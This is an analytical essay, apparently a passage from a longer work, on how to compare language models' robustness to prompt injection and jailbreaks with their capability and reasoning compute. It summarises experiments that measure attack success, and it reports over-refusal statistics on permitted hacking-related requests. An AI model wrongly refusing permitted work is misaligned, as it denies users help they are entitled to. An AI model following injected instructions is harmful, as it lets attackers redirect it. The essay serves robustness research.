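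Language models can refuse requests, whereas a Go program can't decline to play. A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero but is useless. A milder case comes from Anthropic, which gave its models 61 malicious and 61 permitted requests related to hacking, ten times each. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 92.4% of the malicious requests and Opus 5 refused 89.0%, but Sonnet 5 completed only 91.6% of the permitted ones, against 99.8% for Opus 5. Matching two models on ordinary programming tasks would miss this difference, because those tasks don't include the requests that a cautious model wrongly refuses. A comparison should therefore report the refusal rate on harmless requests separately. OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) takes this approach and reports that Astra improves on GPT-5.6 Sol in both unsafe answers and unnecessary refusals.

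Filters outside the model complicate the score further. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the new cyber safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as before, but can also hinder benign users. According to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, Fable 5 passed 22.0% of tasks on one composite measure, but only 17.6% of those where its safeguards switched to an older model. The tester can test either the model alone or the whole product, as long as the task score and the attack success rate come from the same one.

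### OpenAI's experiments with reasoning time

In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues varied how long two early OpenAI reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, reasoned while under attack. They didn't train the models against the attacks. In most tests they also varied the attacker's resources, so those results show how the attacks' success depends on both the model's reasoning time and the attacker's resources.

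The simplest tasks were arithmetic and harder mathematics problems. The prompt told the model to ignore a marked block of text, and the attacker controlled its contents. The attacker won if the model answered 42, the right answer plus one, or seven times the right answer. One attack filled the block with examples of the wrong behaviour, and its budget was the length of the text. In another, a second language model tried up to 25 times and learned from its failures. A third used access to the model's internals to optimise the input, and its budget was the number of optimisation steps.

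Attackers with bigger budgets did better. But with a fixed budget for worked examples, their success on the mathematics tasks fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. Their success also fell towards zero in most settings where o1 answered questions using web pages with injected instructions. More reasoning also helped against the optimised inputs on nearly all tasks, though a large enough attack of this kind still worked at every level of reasoning tested.

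Attack success rates didn't always fall from the start as reasoning increased. When the attacker wanted the model to give seven times the right answer, a little reasoning made the attack more successful, probably because the model needed some reasoning to do what the attacker asked. The success rate declined only with more reasoning.

Reasoning didn't help much with requests for harmful information. The attacking model needed only a few attempts to find a wording that worked, however long o1 reasoned. Zaremba and colleagues attributed this to ambiguity. The attacker often removed the harmful intent from the request, and the grader then counted the attack as successful even though OpenAI's policy might well allow the answer. This explanation seems plausible for many cases, but it also means the test can't show whether reasoning helps when the rules are vague.

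Forty human testers also attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they faced. They then tried their successful prompts at the other levels.

| Reasoning level | 1 (least) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (most) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts before a success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Prompts from other levels that worked | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

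Searching for new prompts resembles a test with fresh adversaries, and reusing prompts resembles a test with old ones. More reasoning helped in both cases, but at different levels. With 80 prompts per level, the reused prompts show no clear gain after level 3, while people looking for new attacks needed about 40% more attempts at level 5 than at level 4. Turning o1-preview from the highest level to the lowest cuts the number of attempts needed from 22.6 to 11.0, which makes each attempt roughly twice as likely to succeed.

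A reasoning setting also controls compute less tightly than a visit count does, because the model decides how long to reason within it. Zaremba and colleagues found that attackers could sometimes get o1-mini to reason less and so make more mistakes, though this worked less well on o1-preview. At all but the lowest setting, they also found that attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the longest reasoning than in typical ones. This doesn't contradict the main result, because the tester chooses the setting, while the length of reasoning within it depends partly on how confusing the case is. As with Go networks that happen to have the same rating, selecting cases by what the system did can give a different answer from changing the setting.

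### Later results point both ways

The 2026 results follow a much less clear pattern. Anthropic's system card gives the share of injection attempts that succeeded against Claude Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 without extra safeguards, both with and without reasoning (which Anthropic calls thinking).

| Test | Opus 4.8, thinking | Opus 4.8, no thinking | Opus 5, thinking | Opus 5, no thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
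| Coding | 7.0% | 17.4% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| Using a computer's screen | 7.1% | 6.2% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Browsing | 31.5% | 17.8% | 3.7% | 4.3% |

Turning thinking off to save money would have made Opus 4.8 easier to attack when coding and harder to attack when browsing. In the identity used for Go, the effect of removing computation is a loss of robustness for coding and a gain for browsing. A new model could therefore look more robust at browsing when compared at equal score than at equal cost.

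The attacks differed between tests, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the task. For coding, the attacker had trained on earlier models and then made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. For browsing, professional testers' attacks were tried ten times in each environment. Thinking may also make little difference to the robustness of the whole product. With Anthropic's strongest safeguards on, 0.08% of browsing attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8, with or without thinking.

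In *RedPhys*, injections succeeded against Qwen3.5-9B in 54.6% of 400 cases with reasoning off, 66.8% with medium reasoning and 66.5% with high reasoning. The success rates of three other attacks, which altered images, hardly changed. The rise for injections is too large to be sampling error. It could be the same early rise that Zaremba and colleagues saw, if a model that writes only 76 tokens is bad at following anyone's instructions, including the attacker's. But nobody has tested that explanation on this model.

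Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) found in *Climbing the Hill* that injections against GPT-5.6 Terra, a cheaper version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, succeeded slightly less often at high effort than at low effort. They didn't retrain the attacker for each setting, so an attacker trained for high effort might do better there and make the decline even smaller. At medium effort, their attacker succeeded in 45.0% of test cases within ten attempts, while attackers trained with two earlier methods never succeeded. Testing with only the earlier methods would have made Terra look completely robust.

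Developers' reports don't always measure strength and robustness at the same effort. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for the August update, measures safety at the lowest reasoning setting, because that setting covers most use, and dangerous capabilities at the highest. Each choice makes sense for its purpose, but the two results together don't describe the system at any one setting. The Go graph that paired strength at 256 visits with attack success at one visit had a similar problem. More usefully, the July card shows how performance changes across effort levels.

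### What the attacker spends

An attack's success rate depends on the number of attempts, and a rate measured at one number of attempts can't be safely converted to another. Anthropic reports a benchmark of 28 scenarios in which a single injection attempt succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol 3.1% of the time. If attempts were independent, at least one of fifteen would succeed 38% of the time, but the measured rate was 20.0%. Attempts aren't independent because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others.

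Attempts also vary in how much computation they take. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, give the example of one model that complies on the first try and another that complies only on the tenth. Both have an attack success rate of 100% after ten queries. They propose measuring the average computation an attack needs to reach a given success rate, such as 50%, which is similar to the training-compute measure for Go.

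Researchers applied the comparison to the open model Tulu 3 at four stages of training. After the second stage, which teaches the model to imitate good answers, an attack with ready-made prompt templates succeeded on 50% of harmful requests within ten queries. After the third stage it succeeded on 67%, and after the fourth on 90%. The average computation needed to reach 50% success fell from 52 to 41 and then to 26 trillion operations. Developers normally release the final version, which was easier to attack than the second-stage one.

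Comparing effort settings with this measure requires some care, because it includes the target's own computation. A model that reasons for twice as long takes more compute to attack even if it fails just as often. The extra compute hinders an attacker who practises on the model and pays for every answer, but not one who has already planted an injection on a web page, because the agent's owner then pays for the reasoning.

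Unequal attacks can also make a new model look less robust than it is. OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU-hours to search automatically for jailbreaks that work across many requests to GPT-5.6, and says it tested this model more intensively than any earlier release. Comparing releases by the number of failures found would therefore be biased against GPT-5.6.

### Are more capable models harder to attack?

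*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) offers little evidence that more capable models resist attacks better, so it gives users little reason to rely on capability scores as a guide to robustness. It describes a 2025 competition in which nearly 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to attack 22 models in 44 scenarios. More than 60,000 of those attempts succeeded. When the organisers replayed the best attacks, most agents broke their rules in nearly every scenario within 10 to 100 queries.

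More capable models were somewhat more robust on average, but the correlation was weak. The models o3-mini and o4-mini had similar capability but very different attack success rates, and the much larger GPT-4.5 was not correspondingly more robust than GPT-4o. Reasoning made Claude 3.7 Sonnet marginally more robust and made almost no difference to o3-mini. To compare capability with robustness, the organisers used attacks that had worked on other models, so these results have the same weakness as tests with old Go adversaries.

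*AgentPerturb* examines ordinary faults instead of attacks. Xu and colleagues took 25 tasks from each benchmark and altered one of four things the agent relies on: the user's request, the written procedures, the context from earlier steps, or the descriptions of its tools. They removed something, added something irrelevant, or made something wrong, which gives twelve kinds of alteration. If *C* is a model's score on the clean tasks and *P* its score on the altered ones, its relative degradation is

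$$100 \times \frac{C - P}{C}$$

All ten models got worse. The average score fell from 70.3 to 55.0 on APEX-Agents and from 25.0 to 18.4 on Toolathlon, relative losses of 21.8% and 26.4%. Models with similar scores on Artificial Analysis's general capability index could differ enormously, as these APEX-Agents results show:

| Model | Capability index | Clean score | Altered score | Relative degradation |
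|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53 | 84.0 | 80.3 | 4.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 52 | 88.0 | 47.0 | 46.6% |
| Kimi-K3 | 60 | 40.0 | 39.0 | 2.5% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 58 | 64.0 | 36.4 | 43.1% |

Across all ten models, the published figures give a rank correlation between capability and robustness of about 0.30 on APEX-Agents and 0.36 on Toolathlon. Neither is statistically significant, but with only ten models, a measured correlation of 0.3 is compatible with a true value from about −0.4 to 0.8, so a fairly strong relationship is still possible. The three most capable models lost less than half as much as the others on average. The large gaps in robustness between similarly capable models are better evidence than these correlations that a capability score can't replace a robustness test.

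Dividing the drop by the clean score corrects for the models' different starting scores. Kimi-K3 could drop by at most 40 points on APEX-Agents and DeepSeek-V4-Flash by 88, so a comparison in points would favour Kimi-K3. But DeepSeek-V4-Flash still did better than Kimi-K3 on the altered tasks after losing nearly half its score, so the relative drop doesn't show which model to use.

Relative degradation also magnifies noise when the clean score is low. Qwen3.8-Max completed 3 of the 25 clean Toolathlon tasks, and its relative degradation was 41%. With the same altered score, it would have been 56% if the model had completed one more clean task and 11% if it had completed one fewer.

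Dividing by the clean score doesn't hold strength or compute fixed either. A skilled model may lose a smaller share of its score because it has more ways to work around a fault. Effective robustness, the measure used in image research, is meant to remove that kind of trend. Faults can also change how much compute a model uses. When Hunyuan-3-High succeeded on altered tasks, it used 73% more tokens on average than when it succeeded on clean ones, mostly because of a few very long runs. An estimate of compute per task based on clean inputs would therefore be too low for an agent that often meets faulty ones.

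Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) had already raised the worry that safety scores might just track capability. They used the wording of their title, *Safetywashing*, to mean presenting capability gains as progress on safety. They scored 26 chat models on a range of capability benchmarks, put the scores on the same scale, and found the weighted combination that varied most between models. This combination, which accounted for about 71% of the variation, served as a general capability score. They then calculated its rank correlation with each safety benchmark.

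Two popular tests of how well models satisfy human preferences had correlations of 0.79 and 0.62 with capability. The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.675 with one another, so these two tests were about as strongly correlated with capability as an ordinary capability benchmark. Ren and colleagues treat correlations below 0.4 as low, but point out that a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good.

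Zaremba and colleagues accept that their results could attract this criticism, since more reasoning makes a model better at nearly everything. They reply that Ren and colleagues found negative correlations between capability and robustness on similar attack benchmarks, so their own tests can't just be measuring capability. This is only a partial answer, because a correlation across different models doesn't show what happens when one model reasons for longer. Its skill and its resistance to attacks may well rise together. If they do, users who later get the same skill from less reasoning may lose some of that resistance, and testing at equal score would show how much.

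### An invented example

Suppose a company uses an old coding agent at high effort and is considering a new one. A tester measures how many of 500 tasks each agent completes. At every setting, the tester also trains a separate attacker with the same budget. All the numbers are invented.

| Agent and effort | Cost per task | Tasks completed | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old, high | $1.00 | 70% | 12% |
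| New, low | $0.25 | 64% | 30% |
| New, medium | $0.50 | 70% | 18% |
| New, high | $1.00 | 77% | 8% |

At equal cost, the new agent completes more tasks and its attack success rate is 4 points lower. At equal score, it costs half as much and its attack success rate is 6 points higher. The 6 points are the 4-point improvement at the old cost plus a 10-point loss from the reduced effort:

$$18 - 12 = (8 - 12) + (18 - 8) = -4 + 10 = +6$$

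By interpolation on the log-odds scale, the new agent would match the old one's 12% at about $0.71 per task and complete around 74% of tasks. In Go, the user could choose that matching budget, but this agent has no setting that costs $0.71. A company that wants to be no easier to attack than before has to pay $1 per task for the high setting, unless the developer offers one between medium and high.

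As in Go, an attacker with the same budget can practice more against the setting that costs less to run. If the attacker pays for the agent's computation, $1,000 covers 1,000 practice runs at high effort and 2,000 at medium effort.

The equal-score result is also less certain than it looks. Between low and medium effort, doubling the computation adds only 6 points to the new agent's score. If the difference between the two agents' scores has a standard error of 2 points, the computation the new agent needs to match the other's score is uncertain by about a third of a doubling, or 26%. Near medium effort, a change of that size shifts the attack success rate by about 4 points. The 6-point regression is then only about one and a half standard errors from zero, even before counting random variation in training the attackers. Leaked tasks that raised the new agent's score would exaggerate the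 regression. If they added 3 points, its real score at medium would be 67%, and it would need about 35% more computation to reach 70%. At that effort, the attack success rate would be around 13%, and the regression would nearly disappear.
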